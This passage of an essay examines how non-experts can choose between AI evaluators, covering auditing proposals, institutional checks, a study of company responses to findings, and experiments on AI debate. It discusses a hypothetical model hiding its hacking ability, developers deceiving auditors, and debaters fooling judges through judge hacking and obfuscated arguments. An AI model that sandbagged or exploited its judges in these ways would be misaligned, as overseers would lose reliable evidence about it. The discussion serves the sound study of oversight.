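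Levy thinks philosophers have little useful advice to give novices about choosing experts, and should instead help improve the conditions in which people place their trust. He compares the problem with one in trade. As societies grew larger and more anonymous, buyers could no longer rely on a seller's personal reputation, so governments regulated some markets, and traders set up associations and stock exchanges. Levy wants similar mechanisms for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people, genuine experts are easier to notice than charlatans, and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. Novices would still use the same cues but be misled by them less often.

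Other philosophers also think that trust can be reasonable without prior checks. In *Believing on Trust*, Kappel (2014) proposes that trust can ground justified belief and knowledge when the people in a social system have certain epistemic properties. On such a view, whether a novice's trust is justified depends more on the state of the system than on the novice's skill.

Guerrero's more specific proposal is a public database of experts that would record their credentials, past successes and evidence about their honesty, such as faked data, undisclosed results or opinions for hire. Other people could contest the entries. Courts, legislatures and journalists could then pick qualified experts at random, so that nobody could choose a witness because of the witness's views. Asking a hundred at random would also show whether an opinion was an outlier. AI evaluation has far fewer experts to draw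 on. The three evaluators that Anthropic named in October 2026 have different specialities, so for some questions a random draw might have only one candidate.

Guerrero also suggests giving experts a stake in being right. He recalls a story that Chinese airline officials responsible for protecting their computers from the millennium bug had to be on a flight when the year 2000 began. Passengers could rely on the officials' concern for their own lives. Something similar might work for evaluators if they were penalized whenever a system they had passed caused a serious incident. But everyone would need to be able to observe the outcome, and some harms might take years to appear.

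Levy acknowledges that his mechanisms could give governments, companies or individuals a power they would be tempted to abuse. Someone would have to decide which news sources deserve a wider reach and screen the entries in Guerrero's database, and most novices could not check those decisions either.

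## The view that trust belongs to checking institutions, and its critics

Levy wants institutions to take over some of the work novices now do when they choose whom to believe. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, had already made a similar case about AI. They argue that ordinary people cannot assess the AI systems around them one at a time, and can reasonably trust AI only if competent authorities set rules for it, check that companies follow them, and visibly punish those that do not.

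### Trusting a system of rules

Research on trust in technology often borrows a model of trust between colleagues. You judge whether a colleague is able, well-meaning and principled, decide whether to risk relying on them, and revise your opinion after seeing what happens. Knowles and Richards think this model fails at every stage when the public deals with AI. People often do not know that an AI system helped to make a decision about them, so they cannot learn from how it behaved. They don't know enough to estimate the risk and have little choice about taking it. Someone whose bank uses an AI system to screen loan applications did not pick the system and cannot switch it off. Public distrust therefore does developers very little harm, and market pressure will not make them more careful.

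Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, Knowles and Richards argue that people in large societies cope by trusting systems. These systems need signs that everyone understands, such as a doctor's white coat, along with norms and people with enough power to enforce them. If rule-breakers go unpunished, the norms lose their force. Trust is also stronger when the system limits its most powerful members than when everyone depends on their goodwill.

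In the AI version, developers would document their systems for expert auditors with the authority to reject bad ones. The auditors' decisions would form something like case law for later auditors to consult. Companies and officials would announce when they had found a harmful system and withdrawn it. The public would not need to understand the systems. Knowles and Richards even think that explaining a model's inner workings to the public would reduce trust, because it would suggest that people have to understand AI to be safe from it.

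This argument rests on sociological theory. Knowles and Richards did not measure whether people trust AI more after seeing a regulator punish someone, and people can also trust a system that does not deserve it. But visible punishment gives novices some evidence. The legislator choosing between Ashdown and Birch could see that a regulator had fined a developer, even without understanding the test the developer failed. The fine would show that the regulator catches some breaches and is willing to act, though not how many it misses. A year without fines would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that developers complied or that the regulator did not check.

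### Planning for overseers to fail

The regulator may itself be careless or too friendly with the companies. Those who design a system of oversight can earn trust for it by assuming that the overseers will sometimes fail, and by giving somebody else the means and a motive to catch them. This approach is called institutionalised distrust. For example, because a court of appeal can overturn a bad ruling, people have more reason to accept the rulings that stand.

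Institutionalised distrust also eases the problem of who vouches for the certifiers, because no single body has to be beyond doubt if several can expose one another's failures. Suppose Ashdown writes 50 reports, five of them carelessly, and an inspector picks ten at random and repeats the work. The inspector has about a 69% chance of picking at least one careless report. Ashdown does not know which ten the inspector will choose, so it has a reason to take care over all 50.

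This works only if the inspector can recognise careless work and Ashdown loses something when the inspector finds it. An inspector who reruns Ashdown's tests with the same faulty software will confirm the mistakes.

The inspector also has to know what the evaluator found. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that both the company and an oversight body receive an evaluator's full report, including the confidential parts. The company could then not hide a bad result. The public would get a structured statement of what the evaluation covered, its overall result and its limitations.

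### The frontier AI auditing proposal

The plan that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026 would turn much of this into a profession. Their auditors would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse of a model, for example in cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, from ordinary errors to a model's pursuit of the wrong goal
- theft of models or of users' data
- social harms, such as addiction to AI or help with self-harm

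For each of these, auditors would check whether the company's claims are true. They would also compare its practices with its own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never released, and poor security can undo the work of making a model safe.

A company's own policies may give an auditor little to check. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear authority to make decisions. This makes it more important to compare companies against regulations and industry practice.

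The auditors would be private organisations, both for-profit and non-profit, because Brundage and colleagues do not want to rely on governments alone for expertise and speed. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that a company could not shop around for a lenient one. The proposal applies institutionalised distrust to the auditors too, through an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and government would approve its standards. Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that already evaluate AI, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional stake in how such a system turns out.

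The proposal also defines four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company's risks more broadly. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

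These levels are central to how the proposal would justify the confidence of people who distrust AI companies. Each higher level asks readers to assume less about the company's honesty. The arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a sceptic believes there is a one-in-five chance that a developer would deceive its auditor. The auditor wrongly passes 10% of unsafe systems when the developer is honest, and all of them when it is deceived:

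false-pass rate = (0.2 × 100%) + (0.8 × 10%) = 28%

The likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 9.5 to about 3.4. A sceptic who starts 50% confident that the system is safe ends up about 77% confident after a pass, instead of 90%. An AAL-4 audit would close that gap, but nobody can carry one out yet. For now, the proposal is more useful to people who think AI companies are careless than to people who think they are dishonest.

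Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire, because a correct conclusion can become misleading within weeks if the developer changes the model or the software around it. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, withdraw the finding automatically when a key assumption no longer held, and review the company again after a major release or a serious incident.

The proposal relies largely on incentives to make developers want or need an audit, such as government contracts that require audits and clearer rules about whether insurance covers harm from AI. A developer that failed an audit might lose customers, which could be a strong penalty for a company that sells to hospitals or defence ministries. But the main recommendations, which give the oversight body power over auditors, do not let auditors stop a release.

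### Warnings that nobody has to act on

Suppose Birch is right that the model can break into networks and hides this ability. If Birch publishes its report and the developer thanks Birch but still releases the model on schedule, people will know more, but the model will be just as dangerous.

Some critics of AI evaluation, including campaigners for a ban on superintelligence, think evaluators now give developers a reputation for openness and get very little in return. In their view, an evaluation is useful only if the law requires developers to submit to outside testing and requires somebody to act on a bad result.

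The critics' most important claim is that evaluation without enforcement can mislead people. A citizen who hears that outsiders tested a model before its release may assume that they would have blocked the release if the model had been dangerous. That would be a sensible inference about a new drug. But if the developer would have released the model whatever the evaluators found, its release is no evidence that they found no danger. To learn what they found, the citizen would have to read the report or hear about it from someone who had.

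Critics also object that evaluation puts the burden of proof on outsiders, since developers carry on unless an outsider shows that a particular model is dangerous. Tests cannot prove that a model has no dangerous abilities, so any remaining uncertainty favours the developer. The critics say that when experts seriously disagree about whether a technology could kill everyone, its makers should have to show that it is safe before they continue. They add that evaluation has drawn money and talented people away from campaigning for laws that would require this.

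Defenders reply that legislators cannot require tests that nobody has invented. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces METR's early account of its purpose, which fits this reply. METR said its top priority was to develop the science of evaluations, and it wanted to build procedures that governments, companies or other outsiders could use. It described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots. If such procedures and trained people already exist, a legislature only has to make their use compulsory.

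American drug regulation gives this reply some support. Companies could once sell almost any medicine, but Congress increased the government's powers over several decades. In 1962, after a public outcry over a drug disaster, it required manufacturers to prove that a drug worked before selling it. Defenders hope that groundwork on evaluation will let governments move faster with AI. The history also supports the critics, because groundwork alone did not produce the 1962 requirement.

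Defenders also point out, correctly, that laws on frontier AI already exist, such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. But the critics are concerned with whether a company must change anything when an outside evaluator reports a danger, and a law about AI need not require that.

These replies show that evaluation can be worth doing before anyone has the power to enforce its results, but they do not address the claim that the public may be misled in the meantime. Evaluators could reduce that danger by stating in each report who, if anyone, has to respond to it, and that publication does not mean approval.

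Cotra accepts much of what the critics want. Cotra thinks the industry will probably need shared technical standards, enforced on every company and across borders, to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Cotra and the critics disagree about what to do first. Cotra would start with published investigations, because people cannot agree on standards until they share an understanding of the current risk and of what companies are doing about it.

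Published evidence can also have effects that do not depend on a regulator. Companies find it hard to share details privately with competitors, so according to Cotra they mostly learn about one another's safety work from what each publishes. Publication also makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator. This does not conflict with Knowles and Richards's doubts about explaining AI to the public, since the published evidence is for experts who can check the evaluators' work.

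### A check that the developer can end

An evaluator that cannot enforce its findings also depends on the developer for access. When Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, Gyges replied that bank supervisors work for the government and banks cannot opt out of supervision, whereas METR's staff would know that Anthropic could remove them if they caused too much trouble. Gyges complains that Anthropic could at least have signed an agreement giving a real auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. Societies let some industries regulate themselves. Gyges's examples are the film, television, music and video game industries, which set their own age ratings and do not claim that their products threaten human survival.

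Gyges ranks this objection as "honestly, least" of several, and considers METR's ties to Anthropic more serious. But the objection would apply even to an evaluator with no such ties. The threat of expulsion can work without a company expelling anyone, because evaluators may soften their findings to keep their access, and the public would then see only a mild report.

METR's work depends heavily on the developer's consent, as its terms with Anthropic show. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For the assessment that METR published on 5 November, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material.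 These terms are better for readers, but a company could insist on worse ones next time.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that exit clauses in some agreements may encourage developers to take part but allow them to keep adverse findings from the public. The public then learns only that a review took place. The paper contrasts this with METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which METR could publish without the approval of the four companies involved.

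Defenders can point to cases in which METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic and kept its access. In its original review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) said the report did not adequately support its conclusion that models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe. METR later updated that review. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

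These reviews are evidence against the idea that an evaluator whose access the company can revoke will say only what the company wants to hear. But METR did not call for Anthropic to withdraw a model in either case. Nobody has yet seen what a developer would do if an embedded evaluator announced that the developer's most profitable model was too dangerous to use.

Gyges's conclusion is therefore too strong if it means that such a check is worthless. An evaluator can pass on useful information while it has access, and if a company expelled one just after a damaging report, the public would have reason to worry, provided it heard about the expulsion. A contract could require both sides to announce when access ends and why, which would discourage a developer from using its power to end access.

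### Whether companies changed anything

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, tests part of this dispute. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published on frontier models between March 2023 and August 2026, then looked for public evidence that companies or policymakers had responded to the findings.

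| What Casper and colleagues counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings with no specific and proportionate public response from the company | 154 (86%) |
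| Of the 211, findings that policymakers took up | 40 |
| Of those 40, cases of binding action | 1 |

A company's response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 significant findings received a response that counted.

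Companies may have responded to some of the other 154 without saying so. If a developer fixed a weakness that outsiders had found, but announced only that it had improved its safeguards, the study would record no response. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the true response rate would be about 57% instead of 14%. Companies may have good reasons for keeping a fix quiet, particularly if describing it would help attackers. They had also had only a few months to respond to findings from the summer of 2026.

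Other limits make the evaluators' influence look larger than it was. A company that credits an outside report may have already known about the problem and planned the same fix, and the study cannot show what companies would have done without the evaluators. The study also relied on judgments about which risks were significant and which responses were proportionate, and Casper contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for stronger outside scrutiny.

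The policy figures are harder to explain away because binding government action is usually public. The single case among 211 findings strongly supports the critics' claim that, so far, hardly anyone has had to act on an evaluator's warning. This does not mean that companies never act on danger. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training after a wave of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, but by then the harm that evaluators try to prevent had begun.

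The number of problems companies fixed in secret matters less for Knowles and Richards's argument. A secret fix may make people safer, but it gives them no reason to trust the system, because outsiders can't tell it from doing nothing. Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal procedures for response, repair and follow-up could make companies act more consistently. Even a simple requirement that companies answer each serious finding publicly within a fixed time would let non-experts see which warnings a company had left unanswered.

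## Whether a non-expert can tell who has the better argument

If companies had to answer every serious finding in public, novices could at least see who had replied. If Birch answers all of Ashdown's objections while Ashdown leaves Birch's unanswered, Birch has what Goldman calls dialectical superiority. Birch's replies only have to look like rebuttals to count, since a novice cannot tell whether they are true.

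Goldman distinguishes having the better argument from mere debating skill, but he also counts quick, smooth replies as a much weaker sign, because they suggest that an expert has already thought about the objection. He admits that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses reply smoothly too. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it, as there was in the time of the sophists and still is in adversarial courts. A large developer can afford to pay for a persuasive demeanour, but a small evaluator probably cannot.

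Money can pay for coaching in rebuttal as well as presentation, which can make good rebuttals weaker evidence that an expert is right. Suppose an expert who is right has a 90% chance of answering every objection, and an expert who is wrong has a 30% chance. Seeing an expert answer every objection then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise a legislator's confidence that the expert is right from 50% to 75%. If coaching raises the wrong expert's chance to 80%, the ratio falls to about 1.1, and the legislator's confidence would rise only to 53%.

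Many novices never see the exchange. Goldman notes that an expert's full defence may appear only in a journal or at a conference, while the public gets a short second-hand account. Someone who reads a news story about Ashdown and Birch may not learn that either of them replied to the other.

### Debate as a deliberate test

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through debates between them on questions too hard for a human to judge directly. Two systems see a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards each system only for winning, so what the systems learn depends on what convinces the judge.

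Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where a judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge might not have thought of either point. The debate ends when one side has no reply that it expects to change the judge's mind.

A short debate can settle a very large question because the debaters examine only the part they disagree about. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion, which is more than the judge can count. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds of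 this, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

Irving and colleagues put this in the language of complexity theory. Let H be a judge who can do only quick checks. Alice wins a two-move debate on a question q if she has a statement x that survives every possible reply y:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

Longer debates add more layers of "there is a statement" and "for every reply". If the debaters play perfectly and the number of moves can grow with the size of the question, such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who can only check a proposed answer is limited to NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach that limit.

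With human judges, truth wins only under certain conditions. The main one is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. The honest debater also has to be able to find the flaw in a false argument, and the judge has to recognise it once someone points it out. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and Irving and colleagues did not know whether human judges were good enough. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) questioned whether the central claim holds for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

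A dispute between Ashdown and Birch would meet these conditions less well than the game. In the game, a system debates a copy of itself, whereas one evaluator may have much better access to a model than the other. The game's rules also differ from Goldman's cue, because a debater can win by refuting one of the opponent's arguments and ignoring the rest, and loses by switching to a new answer halfway through. A novice who counted unanswered points would sometimes pick the wrong winner.

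Irving and colleagues ran a small test in which two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. Together they revealed six pixels to an image classifier that could not see the rest. The classifier was right 59% of the time with random pixels and 89% of the time after a debate. Its accuracy after a debate was only 74% when the lying program did not have to commit to one false answer in advance. A legislator could borrow the commitment rule by asking Ashdown and Birch to write down exactly what they claim before either sees the other's objections.

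### Stories the judge had not read

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about a story they had not read. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues ran longer debates and recruited most of their participants from New York University's debate team. Two debaters who had read a science-fiction story argued before a judge who had not, one defending the right answer to a question about it and the other a wrong one. Each could show the judge short passages from the story, which the software marked as genuine quotations.

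For comparison, the researchers used consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the right answer half the time and for a wrong one otherwise. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. If the two methods worked equally well, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (p = 0.04). When a consultant argued for a wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time. A citizen who reads only a developer's safety report is in a similar position to a judge in a consultancy, but can rarely ask questions.

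Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges made mistakes. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 29%, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge held, and in 25% the judge stopped after one round, before the debaters could answer each other's opening statements. Rhetoric and style caused errors less often. But the debates were in writing, so the judges never saw or heard the debaters, and much of what Brewer means by demeanour could not affect them.

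When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate showed no advantage, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer result with stronger AI debaters and the same kind of story. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no help. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference. When a model was the judge, its verdicts were more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive consultants. A persuasive expert may therefore help a novice if an equally persuasive opponent is present, and mislead the novice otherwise.

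Khan and colleagues limit their findings to debates where the debaters can show verified evidence. Without marked quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell. Each quotation gave the judge an exoteric statement to rely on. Disputes about AI models often lack anything comparable, because the transcripts and logs that would serve as quotations are confidential.

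### Judges who already had an opinion

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used factual claims about COVID-19 because people have opinions about public controversies, but no strong opinions about stories they have never read. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics, and had GPT-4o argue the claims, citing sources.

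| Judges' general view | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised each group's accuracy by about seven percentage points. Consultancy also helped the sceptics somewhat, and the 4.7-point difference between their final accuracy after the two methods could be due to chance. The mainstream judges became less accurate after consultancy, even though their views about the disease were generally sound. When a single consultant argued against a mainstream judge's correct answer, the judge kept it only 39.5% of the time.

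### Ten unfamiliar topics

Most people have no firm opinion on whether a model hides its abilities, and nobody can show them a marked quotation that settles the question. Carro, Mester and colleagues ran the closest experiment so far, published in October 2026 as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited non-experts online and analysed the answers of 507 of them to questions on ten scientific and technical topics, including quantum computers, supersonic aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules).

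Each participant first said which of two general statements about a topic they believed. The researchers balanced the groups so that roughly half of the participants started out wrong. Participants then chose between two more specific statements, read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of each debate, in three turns of up to 100 words. It had no hidden text to quote from. The researchers told participants not to look anything up.

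Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy on the question it was about rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Nineteen of them corrected a wrong answer and four abandoned a right one. The 80 people in the consultancy group, who heard only one side, went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100.

People in the debate study moved towards the truth, but the result does not show that they ended up more accurate than a coin toss. They got 53 of 92 answers right, with a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67%. People who began with the wrong general belief went from 20% to 44% correct, so they were still wrong more often than right. Those who began with the correct belief went from 62% to 70%. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

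Another 89 people answered a question that their debate had not covered. For instance, someone might read a debate about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and then answer a question about an aircraft accident in 2000. These people were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance (p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests). Carro and colleagues still suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because 58.4% is so close to 57.6%. But with groups this small, the true difference between the two rates could be from about 15 points one way to 13 points the other. A legislator who has followed a good debate about a model's hacking skills should not assume that it will help them judge claims about the same model's knowledge of biology.

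Combining several people's answers worked better. Carro and colleagues took the answers of people who had read the same debate and sorted them into 72 groups of three. When they weighted each person's vote by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. With a simple majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussion did not improve accuracy. People who discussed the debate in a chat room were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards, though they became more confident.

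Judges who were more confident after a debate were right more often. Among people who read debates on their own or before a discussion, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 74.0% of answers given with a confidence of 75 or more. But consultancy and discussion both raised confidence without improving accuracy, so a novice's confidence is useful only if it comes from hearing both sides.

| Experiment | Questions | What the experts could show | Accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy after debate |
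|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Stories the judge had not read | Marked quotations | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Stories the judge had not read | Marked quotations | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Claims about COVID-19 | References to sources | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar science and technology | Only their own statements | 49% | 58% |

Judges were about ten percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy in all four experiments, but their accuracy after debate ranged from 88% to 58%. Judges did worse the less the debaters could prove. This fits Khan and colleagues' warning about verified evidence, but the experiments also differed in their questions and in how much practice the judges had, so they cannot establish the cause.

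### The same debates with models as judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers have a reason to use AI models as judges instead. Carro and colleagues had several models that were less capable than the debater judge their debates, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models already knew many of the answers, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy.

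The researchers therefore also instructed models to hold either the correct or the mistaken general belief about a topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved from 50.3% to 60.1%, and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve overall. The researchers had told the models to answer from their assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them good reason, so a model that did not change its mind may only have been following the first instruction.

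In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, judges in the minority often switched to the majority's view, and they did so more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of three, correct minorities abandoned the right answer 25.8% of the time, while mistaken minorities adopted it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

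Mixed panels, which combined different models with different invented backgrounds, showed the opposite pattern. In panels of seven, correct minorities gave way 11.1% of the time and mistaken ones 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The difference between similar and mixed panels was statistically clear only with seven judges, and the researchers cannot say whether the models or the backgrounds caused it. They did not run the same comparison with people.

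### Winning without being right

One of the debates that Carro and colleagues reproduce shows how a fluent falsehood can make Goldman's cue fail. The debater with the true statement pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976 and that the American ban had kept it off profitable routes. Its opponent, which had to argue that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, replied: "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Anyone who remembers Concorde will see that this is false, but to other readers it looks like a proper answer. Since both sides have answered each other, neither looks superior to those readers.

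Outside the experiment, a reader could look up Concorde in a minute, but nobody can do that for the internal tests of an unreleased model. If Ashdown replied to Birch with a confident false statement about those tests, the legislator would have to find somebody with access who was willing to contradict it.

A debater can also exploit the judge's particular weaknesses, which researchers call judge hacking. When the lying program in Irving and colleagues' digit test won, it had usually passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. The rules let the debaters reveal only bright pixels, so the honest program could not show the dark gap that would have ruled out an 8. Carro and colleagues mention a 2026 experiment in which Wells and others trained debaters against a weaker model judge on mathematical problems. Accuracy went up, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

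Anyone can read about the weaknesses of human judges. Some listeners already distrust technology companies, while others think that talk of AI escaping control is science fiction. An advocate who knows the listener's bias can choose true but unrepresentative facts that appeal to it. A good opponent might expose the selection, but the listener must still be willing to accept the correction. Irving and colleagues thought that skilled debaters would probably learn to influence this bias, and that their influence would help only if biases are easier to reduce than to amplify.

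Very long arguments create a different difficulty. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in which one side says the first mistake is on page 1,729. The judge does not understand the terms, so the debaters have to keep breaking the point down until only a simple step remains. That works if the honest debater knows where the mistake is. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports tests with human debaters and judges in which the honest debater often did not know, because a dishonest debater could build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem and had no solution to it.

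Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but not which step is false, and the judge has time to check only ten. If the honest debater has to guess which ten, there is a 99% chance that they will miss the false step and the judge will see all ten of their objections fail.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why asking for a simpler version of an argument may not help. An argument short enough for an AI system to check may become too long for any system to write out once someone breaks it into steps that a human can check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose new rules meant to reduce the problem in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*. Their work is theoretical, and the experiments with human judges described above used much simpler debates.

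A developer could create the same difficulty without meaning to deceive anyone. Its case that a model is safe might fill hundreds of pages and depend on many small judgements about which tests were fair. An experienced evaluator might strongly suspect the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say where the reasoning fails. A novice applying Goldman's cue would then side with the developer, because it had answered every specific objection.

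### What 57.6% is worth to someone deciding on safety

Suppose a regulator who is 80% confident that a system is safe asks one member of the public to read a debate about it and give a verdict. Suppose also that this reader is right 57.6% of the time, as Carro and colleagues' participants were, and equally often about safe and unsafe systems. The reader would then call 42.4% of unsafe systems safe. A verdict of "safe" would have a likelihood ratio of 0.576 ÷ 0.424, or about 1.4, and would raise the regulator's confidence from 80% to 84%. A pass from the lax evaluator with a 60% false-pass rate would raise it slightly more, to 86%.

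A weighted vote of three readers, which is right 65.3% of the time, would raise the regulator's confidence to about 88%. If readers did as well as the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, a single verdict would raise it to about 97%. How much a regulator can learn from a debate therefore depends on whether it resembles the debates about stories, where judges could rely on genuine quotations, or the debates about unfamiliar science, where they had only the debaters' word.

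The 57.6% figure comes from people who spent a few minutes on one short text and could not look anything up. A regulator can take weeks, hire specialists and demand documents, so it should do better. But the two sides in those debates were equally skilled and had equal space, and a small evaluator may not match a large developer in either. Claude Opus 4.5 was also no longer the most capable model by October 2026, and nobody has repeated the experiment with debaters as persuasive as the best current models.

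In the consultancy experiments, people who heard only one side of an unfamiliar question did no better than chance. These results apply more directly to current practice, because most safety reports are published without an opposing argument. How convincing a developer's report or a critic's essay sounds to a novice is therefore close to worthless as evidence.

The legislator could learn more from Ashdown and Birch by asking them to predict a result that a novice can check. Each could write down in advance what they expect from the test that gives the model ten times as long for each task, and a third laboratory could then run the test and publish the result. If the model broke into the network, the legislator would not need to judge anybody's arguments. If the model failed again, that would settle less, because Birch could still say that it failed deliberately.

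## What a track record shows about an evaluator

If Ashdown and Birch made checkable predictions about every model they examined, the legislator could eventually compare how often each had been right. Goldman thinks such a record may be a novice's best evidence, but he raises the puzzle that scoring an expert's past answers seems to require the knowledge a novice lacks.

### How a novice can score an expert

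Goldman solves the puzzle with the example of an astronomer who predicts an eclipse in Santa Fe. Novices can't judge the prediction when the astronomer makes it, but they can check it on the day of the eclipse. A novice who learns that an astronomer has got many such predictions right can infer that the astronomer has information and a method that other people lack, even if the novice understands neither.

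A correct answer to a yes-or-no question may be luck, but Goldman notes that many questions experts answer have a huge number of possible answers. A doctor has tens of thousands of medicines to choose from, and the engineers who first landed a spacecraft on the moon had to find a series of steps that worked among indefinitely many that did not. One such success is better evidence of expertise than several correct yes-or-no answers.

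Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally learn the track records of both experts in a dispute. A juror, for instance, cannot leave the courtroom to research a witness's past testimony.

Records can mislead even when they are easy to find. Huang points out in *Track Records* that a top scientist who takes on only extremely difficult questions may have a worse record than a less able colleague. Experts may also prefer to share their controversial opinions, because settled ones attract little interest, so the public judges them on an unrepresentative sample of their views.

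Huang's main argument sets these problems aside and uses a computer simulation in which everyone can see everyone else's full record. Simulated scientists try to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. Each one tosses the coin once per round and revises its estimate, some with more random error than others. The simulation scores their forecasts with a version of the Brier score:

score = 1 − (p − x)²

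Here p is the forecast probability of heads, and x is 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. A forecast of 30% earns 0.91 after tails and 0.51 after heads.

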